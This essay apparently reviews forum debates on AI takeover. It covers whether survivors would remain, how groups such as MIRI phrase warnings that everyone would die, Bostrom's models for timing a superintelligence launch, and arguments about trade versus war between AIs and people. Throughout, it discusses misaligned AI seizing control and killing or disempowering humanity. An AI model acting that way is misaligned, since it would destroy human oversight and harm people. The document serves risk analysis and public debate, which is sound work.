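Counting on a mild takeover is still dangerous, because people can't try again if it turns out to be deadly, whereas preparing for a deadly takeover that would have been mild only means putting too many resources into prevention. This is a good argument for precautions that are a small burden compared with the deaths they might prevent, but not for every precaution. One reader of Greenblatt's notes never knew how seriously to take the percentages in such posts. Another shared some of this doubt, but found that even seemingly very optimistic assumptions left an unacceptably high risk of a very bad outcome.

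### Who should find these reasons convincing

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. A takeover would change who is born later, so someone with this view would judge it mainly by what happens to people alive today.

| Reason for urgency | For someone who cares only about people alive now | For someone who also cares about future generations |
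|---|---|---|
| Many people would die | Applies fully | Applies, but may be a small part of the loss |
| Survivors would lose control | Applies, if control or secure comfort matters to them | Applies to their descendants too |
| The long-run future would be worse | Mostly does not apply | Often the main reason |
| Survival could be worse than death | Applies fully | Applies, and the suffering could last much longer |
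| The forecast is unreliable | Applies to deaths and suffering | Applies to the value of the future as well |

A reader of Greenblatt's notes similarly distinguished two kinds of doom. In one, everyone dies suddenly within the next century. In the other, vastly fewer humans are born and thrive over the next 500 or more years than otherwise would. The reader thought the second much more likely. If everyone now alive lived out a good life first, someone with a person-affecting view would have little reason to mind the second, unless people alive today might live long enough to see that future.

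Shulman thinks most people care far more about whether they, their loved ones and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. Soares doubts this. He accepts that many people say they mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and those close to them, but guesses that they would change their minds on reflection. If Shulman is right, arguments about distant galaxies will persuade few people, and the case for urgency depends mostly on whether people would die and how AIs would treat the survivors.

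### What would remove the urgency

For someone who cares only about people alive now, expecting most people to survive a takeover is not nearly enough to make the risk less than urgent. With a 22% chance of takeover, even a fatality rate of 1% means almost 18 million expected deaths. For the risk not to be urgent, a takeover would have to kill hardly anyone, leave the survivors living well and securely, and carry a negligible chance of fates worse than death.

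Survivors of a takeover could gain a great deal, perhaps including cures for every disease, but people could also expect those benefits from powerful AI that they still controlled. The benefits are therefore a reason to accept a takeover only if the alternative is to go without such AI. In that case, if a takeover killed 25% of people, each survivor would have to gain a third as much as each victim lost for the gains to balance the losses. At 50%, each would have to gain as much as a victim lost, and at 90%, nine times as much. The fatality rate could easily change someone's mind here, unlike in most decisions about preventing a takeover.

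Someone who cares about future generations and expects people to survive an AI takeover would still have reason to treat it as urgent, unless they also believed that AIs would use the universe about as well as humans would or that the effects of a takeover would fade. Neither belief follows from expecting people to survive.

Preventing a takeover would also not be urgent if people could do nothing to change the odds, or if the odds were extremely low. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of a takeover that would kill half of humanity means 400,000 expected deaths.

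Finally, Shulman worries that people can't safely leave the problem until later, which would make it urgent as well as important. He expects progress to be so fast once AI systems speed up AI research that people may have very little time to fix a fault that appears only in systems near human ability. He does see some hope of fixing such faults late, because dangerous motives might develop only towards the end of training, when people could already be using AI to build better tests and lie detectors. Someone who is more confident that this would work has less reason to hurry now.

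## Whether to tell the public that everyone would die

The case for preventing a takeover doesn't depend on everyone dying, but some of the best-known public warnings say that everyone would. Yudkowsky said so on podcasts in 2023, MIRI made it a central message in 2024, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares put it in the title of a book. Shulman and Greenblatt also want to prevent a takeover, but they dispute this claim and object to campaigners making it so confidently.

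### Shulman's objection and Soares's reply

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman argued that telling the public AI will almost certainly kill everyone would be deceptive if the speaker knew it was false. Soares cares most about what happens to the rest of the universe, while most people, in Shulman's view, care far more about whether they and their families will die. The claim could therefore frighten them into supporting measures that Soares wants mainly for another reason.

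A sincere speaker can also come to make a claim because it is useful. Shulman wanted Soares to check the claim that everyone would die as carefully as he would if it made his job harder. Shulman gave the example of climate activists, who should not say that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans, even though missing it could do great harm.

Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be stuck in the solar system forever with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. As far as he could tell, every plausible future after a takeover involved something he would clearly call death. He described it as a fire that consumes the bodies of you and everyone you love and sends you to "whatever afterlives are in store".

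He did find some exotic afterlives plausible, such as aliens restoring people from stored records or someone recreating them in a simulation. But he saw no need to mention these possibilities every time he warned people that they would die. He pointed out that most people say they believe in an afterlife, yet they still warn their friends about deadly dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

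Shulman thanked him for the clarification and said his remaining objections were about the facts. He thought an AI could easily spare the resources to let survivors travel beyond the solar system and use advanced technology.

Soares's reply answers the charge of insincerity well. His comparison with the afterlife also works for rescues after people have died, but it doesn't cover an AI that never kills them, which is the case Christiano and Shulman had in mind. Leaving that case out is reasonable only if it is very unlikely. Soares said he had given these questions limited attention because he was mostly focused on making the future of the universe wonderful, so he had not done the careful checking that Shulman asked for.

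### MIRI's central message

In 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy for persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. MIRI argued that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, "including their children".

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, and to build up credibility and not risk it by seeming weird. She rejected the advice for three reasons. Many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public, so somebody needed to be candid. Audiences were numb to ordinary political speech and knew when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, she didn't think mild language could win support for anything as drastic as a worldwide shutdown.

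Commenting on MIRI's strategy, Greenblatt objected that if MIRI was going to say plainly what it thought, it should resolve whether it really thought that literally everyone would die. He considered the arguments for this quite weak. He put the chance of everyone dying below 50% if AI took over, though he saw a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths.

He suggested that MIRI either say misaligned AI would kill "high fractions of humanity", or keep its message and seriously answer the arguments that an AI might care slightly about people or keep them alive for trade. He didn't insist that MIRI mention every strange possibility. If AIs physically killed everyone and sold scans of a few brains to aliens, he thought it would be fair to say they had killed all of us.

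Greenblatt worried that reasonable people would hear "literally everyone", ask whether that was true, and find that MIRI had not answered the best objections. He feared that potential allies would then have to distance themselves from MIRI. He also doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares were very committed to the claim. He accepted that someone who put its probability above 75% could honestly make it without qualification, but suspected that the two put it lower.

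A MIRI staff member replied with a stricter standard. They would be uncomfortable saying that AI was going to kill everyone if they saw even a 10% chance of humanity getting a small future, such as life on an asteroid converted into a computer, but they thought the chance was far lower. They saw a risk that MIRI's messages would become deceptive, because MIRI argued mostly about extinction while caring more about the rest of the universe. If MIRI came to expect people to survive without control of the rest of the universe, they would want MIRI to change its message, even to a less punchy one.

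Both sides therefore agreed that a speaker needs to be fairly sure everyone would die before saying so without qualification. They disagreed mostly about how likely people are to survive.

### How much a short message can leave out

Duleba thought that mentioning aliens who buy brain scans would use up audiences' tolerance for strange ideas, and that few people would find the possibility reassuring anyway. A commenter pointed out that she had said she was ignoring advice to avoid strange ideas, and complained that she had ignored Christiano's arguments that an AI might care slightly about humans.

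Others defended a simpler message. One commenter thought that people new to the topic would want to know that extinction was possible, and would not want to spend much time on the idea that AIs might later simulate people as pets. Another recommended what forum members call onion honesty, in which a speaker gives a simple version first and more detail to anyone who asks, and nothing left out should surprise the audience later. A critic replied that a speaker could pass this test and still select facts to win people over, and preferred to ask whether the speaker was trying to inform people or to get a particular decision out of them.

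Whether it is misleading to say that everyone would die depends on the kind of survival left out. Kaj Sotala thought most reasonable people would consider surviving as brain scans, at the mercy of an AI that might torture them, no better than death. Habryka agreed that a speaker could leave out survivors of that kind. But he thought Greenblatt had in mind a future in which humans might get a solar system or two and live decent lives, and leaving that out would matter a good deal.

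Another commenter suggested that people often imagine different things when they talk about survival. Some imagine an AI keeping brain scans on a hard drive for trade, while others imagine a violent coup that kills part of humanity and leaves the survivors living fairly normal lives under AI surveillance. The commenter expected the average person to find the first scenario much more alarming, and not necessarily for bad reasons.

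Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who said his views were like MIRI's but less extreme, put the chance of literal extinction below 50%. He called this cold comfort, because he thought something comparably bad was more likely than not. His view is a good reason not to reassure people, but "everyone will die" still doesn't accurately describe what he expects.

### The book's title

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the claim without qualification. An almost identical sentence appears in *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger that MIRI put on its website in February 2025, some months before the book came out. But *The Problem* is more careful elsewhere. It says extinction is the expected outcome if people build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and that MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction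 above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

That 90% has to allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. If that chance were 5%, the probability of extinction if somebody does build it would be at least 90 in 95, or about 95%. This is well above the 75% that Greenblatt would accept for an unqualified statement, which counts against his suspicion that MIRI's leaders did not believe their message. It doesn't show that they are right, and they may count some outcomes as death that he would not.

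The title is also conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares are not predicting that everyone will die whatever people do, and MIRI says governments can avert the catastrophe by halting progress towards superintelligence. Someone who hears only the second half of the title could easily miss this.

In 2024, MIRI had already planned a short book for general audiences and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. The online material discusses slight concern for humans and rescue by aliens, so MIRI has partly made the argument Greenblatt asked for. But far more people will see the book's title than read the online discussion, and they can't learn from the title that other researchers who fear a takeover expect many people to survive one.

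Shlegeris made a similar complaint about how *The Problem* handles the speed of progress. He thought AIs of roughly human ability might exist for several years before superintelligence arrived, which would give people time to study misalignment and get help from AI. He thought MIRI's introduction should mention those years even if MIRI believed they would not save anyone, because many thoughtful readers would disagree with MIRI on this point.

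Someone who had edited the introduction replied that MIRI's view was already fringe, and that including every variation on it could drive the public away. Readers might also conclude that some clever people had the problem under control. This is a good reason to keep an introduction short, but a weaker one for leaving out a possibility that would change how many readers expect to die.

Someone can reject the book's argument and still take the danger seriously. *On AI Doom*, an essay about the debate over existential risk, argues against the book in one section and has a later section called "Everybody Might Still Die".

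### Other ways to describe the danger

A commenter on MIRI's strategy suggested saying that AIs might violently take over the world. Duleba replied that this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which plucky humans band together and defeat the robots. She wanted to convey a total loss of control. Someone also replied that humans might well end up fighting AIs that had some human allies, and that the humans fighting them could plausibly win, so the public should not typically imagine an immediate and total loss of control either.

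The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which MIRI quotes, says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. It doesn't specify how large the risk is, so it can be endorsed both by someone who thinks a takeover has a one-in-eight chance of killing everyone and by someone who thinks death is nearly certain.

Every short description of the danger leaves something out:

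| Wording | What it makes clear | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| "Everyone will die" | The worst outcome for people alive today | That many researchers who fear a takeover expect survivors |
| "AI might kill everyone" | Extinction is possible | How likely it is, and that survivors could lose control |
| "AI will kill a large share of humanity" | Mass death | What happens to the survivors and the long-run future |
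| "AIs might violently take over the world" | AIs seize power by force | How many people die, and that AIs might gain power peacefully |
| "Humanity could lose control of its future" | The loss could be permanent | That billions of people might die |
| "Humanity could be disempowered" | People could survive and still lose a great deal | How bad life might be, since many people already feel powerless |
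| "AI is an existential risk" | The long-run future is at stake | Whether the speaker means extinction |

A slightly longer sentence can avoid many of these problems, such as "AI might permanently take control of the world from humans and kill billions of people, perhaps everyone." Greenblatt could say this honestly, and so could MIRI, though it would probably think the sentence understated the danger.

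People also disagree about which wording would persuade the public. MIRI hopes that blunt speech will get through to people who ignore politicians. A critic in the same discussion predicted that MIRI would sound like one of hundreds of groups that think the world is about to end, and recommended focusing on things people already dislike about AI, such as lost jobs and copyright infringement. Another commenter replied that people already find it intuitive that something smarter than us would be dangerous, since most would not feel safe if a more capable alien species visited Earth.

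These are guesses about psychology, and MIRI acknowledges that it is hard to measure how well its op-eds, podcasts and interviews work. Researchers could test the guesses by showing different wordings to similar groups and measuring how worried each group became. They should also ask people to estimate their own chance of dying, because a test that measured only worry would favour exaggeration.

The exaggeration may not be very useful, since a takeover that would kill half of humanity is alarming enough. A campaigner who claims without good grounds that everyone would die risks losing the trust of people who check the claim.

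### When survival sounds like safety

Talking about survival can mislead people in the opposite direction. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a forum post from July 2025, takes its title from the motte and bailey, a debating trick in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards. Here the modest claim is that AI will probably not cause "doom", which many people take to mean killing everyone or something about as bad. The bold claim is that humanity will probably keep most of its future.

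The post points out that a 20% chance of doom is compatible with a 90 to 98% chance of existential catastrophe. At those odds, out of 100 possible futures, 20 would end in doom, 70 to 78 would avoid doom but lose most of what the future could have held, and only 2 to 10 would turn out well. Someone who heard only the 20% figure could easily think the other 80 futures were fine.

Christiano reduces this risk by giving separate estimates for takeover, mass death and a ruined future. Someone who quoted only his 11% estimate for a takeover that kills most people would leave out his 46% estimate that humanity irreversibly messes up its future.

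Using "existential risk" for all of these outcomes causes a different problem. One commenter on the post argued that when people call a war existential for a country, they mean that it could destroy the country, not that it could limit its growth, and that listeners would consider it a dishonest trick to use the word for lost growth. Someone replied in defense of the broader meaning, saying it reminds people that the far future matters, especially when they are deciding how soon to risk building powerful AI.

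The participants could not agree on better definitions. One wanted to use "x-risk" only for extinction and "doom" for a bad future that people might survive. Another used "doom" to mean something very bad happening to humanity, which could include the death of a tenth of the population. A third counted something as an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed more than 99.999% of humanity's potential, because a future with 1% of that potential could still be incredibly good. Campaigners who use any of these terms in public therefore need to say what they think would happen to people.

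Nesov wants to keep the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone, strictly about extinction. In *Levels of Doom*, he calls this "a good fence to maintain". But he also notes that warnings about extinction may fail with people who want superintelligence for its own sake, because they may consider extinction unlikely and not mind disempowerment much.

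### Warnings about control in 2026

Some of the most prominent warnings of 2026 have been about control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Altman and president Brockman published on 30 November, says that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people must preserve their agency, their freedom and humanity's control over its own future. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity lose that control.

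They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a company broke it.

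Researchers who expect extinction and those who expect survivors can both accept a warning about control, because they agree that people would lose it in a takeover. The warning also covers dangers other than a takeover by misaligned AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the statement's line that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman had told the New York Times twelve days earlier that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and had called handing it over a "terrible idea".

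Many people would not guess from a warning about losing "control" that they might die. Others might not mind losing control if they expected to live well. Hubinger's warning in September was much clearer about death, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Because he gave a probability and a time frame, people could understand how seriously he took the danger without thinking he was sure everyone would die.

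## How much delay the view supports

The reasons for urgency don't settle how much to spend on making AI safe or how long to delay it. Delay needs a separate argument because, if powerful AI would cure most diseases, some of the people who die during the delay could have lived. This matters most to someone who cares mainly about people alive today and expects many of them to survive a takeover.

### Large safety efforts, but not a long pause

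In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urges people to say openly what they believe about the danger. In the discussion that followed, a commenter asked Habryka why it mattered that extinction is worse than eight billion deaths. The commenter assumed that, at Habryka's odds of extinction, eight billion deaths would already outweigh the lives AI could save through medicine.

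Habryka thought this was far from obvious. He argued that someone who gives no weight to future people should mostly want the current generation to stop ageing, and he thinks AGI is probably the best way to achieve that. He posted rough figures from ChatGPT for the share of people alive in 2025 who will die if nothing changes: 8% within 10 years, 25% within 20, 49% within 30 and 86% within 50. He considers it unreasonable to give future people no weight. He guessed that even on that view it would be dumb to rush towards AGI as companies do now, but that he would argue for a slowdown less forcefully and that some ways of slowing AI would do more harm than good.

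He also thought the view had an absurd consequence. Its supporters would delay AI only if each year of delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. If they kept accepting a 1% risk every year, humanity would probably die out within a century. Another commenter replied that people would face this choice only once, because AI is probably the only big trade-off between longer lives and human control of the future.

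This commenter thought that concern for living people alone easily justified massive investment in safety, and that many useful measures would hardly delay AI. That concern probably also justified waiting about ten years before building wildly superhuman AI. During that time, people could use tightly controlled AIs, at or just below the level of top human experts, to help with safety and perhaps to reduce deaths from disease. But the view would not support the sort of long pause that MIRI often discusses. The commenter saw only about a 7% chance that the world would do nearly as much as this view calls for.

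By Habryka's figures, 8% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, unless medicine improved in the meantime. Christiano's estimates of a 22% chance of takeover, with half of people dying if it happens, imply an expected death toll of about 11% of humanity. To save as many people as would die during the delay, it would have to remove almost three-quarters of that risk, assuming that survivors of a takeover would also get the cures AI is expected to bring. About half of the people now alive would die during a 30-year pause. On Greenblatt's estimate of expected fatalities, even a certain takeover would kill no more than that on average. MIRI's leaders expect nearly everyone to die, so they could defend a 30-year pause for the sake of living people alone.

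Another participant suggested fighting ageing directly, since the AI industry was spending around $200 billion a year and longevity research received less than $10 billion. Habryka guessed that AGI would still be the better investment for that purpose, because humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand.

### The risk worth a year's delay

Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, argues that people who want faster AI and people who want caution mostly want the same outcome. Whoever gets their way therefore wins only if they are right about the danger, much as a dog that escapes onto a road has won only if the road is safe. Several readers replied that people also disagree about values, and some of them estimated how much risk reduction would make a year's delay worthwhile:

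| Who | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Riggs | 1 percentage point | Counting everyone now alive equally, and nobody else |
| Matthew Barnett | Nearer 1 point than 0.1 | Common-sense values |
| Greenblatt | 0.1 points | His own view, including other disasters that could happen during the delay |
| Habryka | 0.01 points | What society would accept |
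| Greenblatt | 0.002 points | His own view if the only cost of delay is people dying |

Riggs's figure comes from the death rate, which is about 1% a year (Greenblatt puts it at 0.7%). Riggs added that someone who cared mostly about their own young children might accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 points or even 0.02, because children are so unlikely to die in any given year.

Greenblatt's figure of 0.1 points is for a world where at least the United States is already taking strong action against misalignment. He thinks there is about a 1% chance each year of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, that might result in powerful AI being built under a worse government. Habryka would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, but he agreed that Greenblatt's figure made sense once it included such shocks.

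Greenblatt guessed that common-sense values would also give a figure nearer 0.1 points than 1, because people care more about their children growing up than about defeating old age. Barnett, who wants faster AI mainly for the sake of people alive today, pointed out that societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt replied that societies also spend little on stopping ageing. He thought his common-sense figure would change by no more than a factor of three depending on whether a takeover kills people.

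They disagreed even more about what a pause would achieve. Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and doubted that a one-year pause would lower it much, because safety researchers learn from seeing AI used in the real world. Greenblatt would pause once AIs can do all safety-relevant work. He would stop only improvements in general ability and let people keep finding uses for existing systems. He thought two years of this could cut the risk of takeover by around a half, or maybe a third.

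By Riggs's estimate, a two-year pause has to lower expected fatalities by two percentage points to be worthwhile. If expected fatalities are 11% without a pause, cutting them by a third is a reduction of 3.7 points, which justifies the pause even for someone who cares only about living people. If they are 4%, the same cut is only 1.3 points, and the pause is not worthwhile by that standard. Someone with Barnett's estimate of the risk could therefore reject the pause without disagreeing with Greenblatt about values.

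Greenblatt also considered a case where waiting does not make AI safer. He guessed, though he was pretty unsure, that a common-sense view concerned only with living people would then support delaying AI forever if expected fatalities exceeded a threshold somewhere between 5% and 20%. Bostrom's calculation gives a much higher threshold.

### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it is also unsafe. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as simulations, aliens and trade between superintelligences.

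His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

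(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that is certain to kill half of humanity then counts the same as one with a 50% chance of killing everyone. He adds that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, since it is far from certain that everyone would die, and he cites Christiano and Greenblatt for this. But Christiano and Greenblatt expect survivors partly because an AI might trade with aliens or worry about being in a simulation, and Bostrom has set those possibilities aside.

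### Survivors with ordinary lifespans

Replacing *x* with the share of people who die also assumes that every survivor gets the full 1,400 years. An AI with slight concern for people might keep them alive without doing this for them. Bostrom does not work through that case, but one can extend his model by adding a third outcome. Let *p* be the chance of a takeover, *s* the share of people who survive it and *L* the number of years they have left. Life expectancy after a launch is then:

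(1 − *p*) × 1,400 + *p* × *s* × *L*

With Christiano's 22% chance of takeover, the results are:

| What a takeover does | Life expectancy after a launch |
|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 1,092 years |
| Kills half, and survivors live 40 more years | 1,096 years |
| Kills nobody, and everyone lives 40 more years | 1,101 years |
| Kills half, and survivors live 1,400 more years | 1,246 years |

By this measure, surviving without a longer life is almost as bad as dying. If a takeover spared everyone but left them with ordinary lifespans, each person would lose 1,360 of the 1,400 years they could have had. All four figures are still far above the 40 years that people can expect without superintelligence, so launching would still be better than never launching, whichever of these takeovers is assumed.

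The claim that a 100% chance of misalignment could be tolerable depends on how long survivors live. If a takeover is certain and half of people survive it, each survivor would have to live more than 80 years afterward for launching to give a higher average life expectancy than never launching. If survivors lived only 40 years, average life expectancy would fall from 40 years to 20.

Death and an ordinary life come out nearly equal in value partly because the calculation counts distant years in full. In some of his later models, Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, so years of life count for less the further off they are. An ordinary remaining life is then worth 56% as much as a 1,400-year life, instead of 3%, and the limit on *x* falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, as he sometimes assumes, the limit is 72%. Someone who discounts the future therefore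 has a much stronger reason to care whether people survive a takeover.

### Choosing when to launch

Few people would choose between launching today and never launching if they could wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom's first timing model assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying at a constant rate. The best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

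Here *p*₀ is the risk of an immediate launch, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress is *r*, which equals −ln(1 − *g*) if safety work removes a share *g* of the risk each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives:

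| Risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays are justified when safety work helps at a moderate pace, because waiting gains little if the work barely helps and need not last long if it helps quickly. The exact length of the new lifespan hardly matters. Replacing 1,400 years with a million only shortens the 8.8-year delay to 8.2 years, though one reader thought it would make an immediate launch best in almost every case.

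The best length of delay can depend more on how long survivors live than on whether anyone survives. Suppose the chance of takeover starts at 22% and safety work removes a fifth of it each year. If a takeover kills everyone, the best delay is about 3.6 years. If half of people survive with ordinary lifespans, it is only about three weeks shorter. If those survivors instead get 1,400 years of life, the best delay falls to about six months. Expecting survivors therefore weakens this case for delay mainly if one also expects the AI to give them much longer lives.

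The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. With a constant death rate of one in 40 per year, about 22% of people die in the first ten years, compared with 8% in the figures Habryka posted. Most people alive today are not old, so they are less likely to die soon than a constant rate implies and more likely to die several decades from now.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Discounting the future usually lengthens the best delay, because the risk of dying soon counts almost fully while the extra centuries count for less. But if life after the launch would be much better, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner. People may also value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Allowing for this lengthens the best delay somewhat.

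A more detailed version separates the time until AGI exists from any pause before people put it to full use. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year, before the work becomes harder. In many cases, the best pause comes soon after AGI arrives and lasts for months or a few years. It can even be worth reaching AGI sooner to start this research. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

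This is close to Greenblatt's idea of pausing when AIs can do the safety work. Bostrom also models testing the system as it gets safer, and finds that people should launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests only help if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The best date to launch AGI differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier date. A medical breakthrough made without AGI would favour a later date. If ageing were about to slow by 90%, people could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten years.

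Bostrom does not think these results settle what governments should do. A badly designed pause could drive AI work underground or into the military, or let computing power build up and make progress more explosive once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds it more attractive for a leading company to use some of its lead to work on safety, though he notes current leads last only a few months. One critic thought Bostrom's worry about pausing too early might have applied in 2023 but no longer did in 2026.

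### What the model leaves out

Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long, pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. He added that in the surgery comparison, a social planner decides when to operate and the patient's wishes don't count. He expected people to ignore the paper's assumptions and quote it to support a vague sense that faster AI is good.

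Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this moral view all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. People might prefer a later launch if they want their children to live, or an earlier one if they want their parents to live.

David Patterson, a reader of *Winning the power to lose*, illustrated why consent matters with the example of injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of letting her live to 200. Her life expectancy would rise, but her mother would be furious. Someone else compared this to early smallpox inoculation, which was also dangerous. But parents could refuse inoculation for their children, while nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone.

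Habryka thought Bostrom's choice of moral view largely determined his answer. If only people alive now count, and only AI can make them live for centuries, then humanity should of course take enormous risks to build it. He also objected to equating this view with the interests of existing people, who care about humanity's future. For example, governments plan decades ahead for climate change and store nuclear waste with future centuries in mind.

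Bostrom answered that governments still spend much more on current citizens than on future generations, and often leave those generations with debt. His earlier papers instead counted all possible future people, which he considers even further from how societies make decisions. Barnett also doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this was very different from not minding if humanity died out.

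Even modest concern for future generations changes the results a lot. One commenter altered the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, this change lengthens the delay from about 9 years to 22 and lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

Another critic focused on the footnote about the share of people who die. In the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying. The critic argued that the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not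 what risk is acceptable. He also thought there could be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results were the same.

The critic's comparison shows why an average death toll is not enough to decide how long to wait. Greenblatt considers the long-run future as well as people alive now, and his own figure for a year's delay is 0.002 points, 500 times smaller than Riggs's. He would therefore accept a much longer delay than someone who counted only living people.

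Several readers pointed out that people might also live longer without AI, by funding more research on ageing or by preserving their brains in the hope that later medicine could revive them. Bostrom models a fall in death rates before launch, but does not estimate how likely that is. He agreed that progress in either area would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that few people choose preservation and that research on ageing has been slow.

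The model also treats early death as the worst possible result. It would count all 1,400 years of survival as a gain, even if those years only prolonged a fate worse than death.

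## How advocates of faster AI use the idea of survival

Acceleration advocates want companies to develop AI at least as fast as they do now. Since some of the researchers most worried about a takeover expect many people to survive one, these advocates could be expected to quote them often. They seldom do. They rely mostly on other arguments, and it is easy to run three of their claims together:

1. AIs will probably not take over.
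2. If AIs do take over, they will leave people alive.
3. Even if AIs replaced people completely, most of what the future could hold would not be lost.

Only the second of these three claims is about survival. Someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two. Christiano and Greenblatt accept a weak form of the second, in which many people live and many die.

### Room for both

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up research into AI capabilities. Yudkowsky wrote his essay on sunlight to argue against a claim he considers common among e/acc supporters, that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The claim is easier to find in replies like his than in accelerationists' own arguments. Barnett, who has argued for faster AI at length, does not rely on it.

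Christiano argues that some people would survive an AI takeover, partly because space is so large that an AI could easily spare them. That doesn't give an AI a reason to spare them, so he also looks for motives it might have.

### Trade instead of war

In April 2024 Barnett gave a reason to expect peace with AIs even if they aren't kind. He was commenting on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett replied that, according to many social scientists, powerful groups mostly avoid war because it is risky and destroys things both sides want, not because they share values. Rational parties usually do better by striking a deal, as long as they can negotiate and know enough about each other. In a standard economic model, people care nothing about strangers' goals,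 yet the model doesn't predict constant war between them. Barnett sees no reason it should predict constant war between people and AIs.

Suppose people and AIs are dividing up everything there is to own. Both sides know that the AIs would win a war with 99% probability, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of the total by fighting. War is then worth 99% − 5% = 94% to the AIs, so they should accept any deal that gives them more than that. War is worth 1% − 5% = −4% to people, so any deal that leaves them with less than 6% is better for both sides than fighting.

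This deal is available even if the AIs care nothing about people. But the share people get can be no larger than the share the AIs would lose in a war, plus people's own small chance of winning. If the AIs later became certain to win and would lose only one part in a million by fighting, people could get at most a millionth. Barnett worries less than most about small shares because he thinks people could live very well on less than 1% of the world's income.

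The computer engineer Wei Dai answered that economists are still pretty confused about why wars happen, and that many departures from the simplest model do predict war. Suppose the AIs believe they have a 99% chance of winning, but people believe their own chance is 50%. With the same costs as before, the AIs insist on at least 94% and people on at least 45%. These demands add up to 139%, so no deal can satisfy both sides. Barnett said this generally made sense to him. Dai also thought that people's empathy for one another must contribute something to the peace between them.

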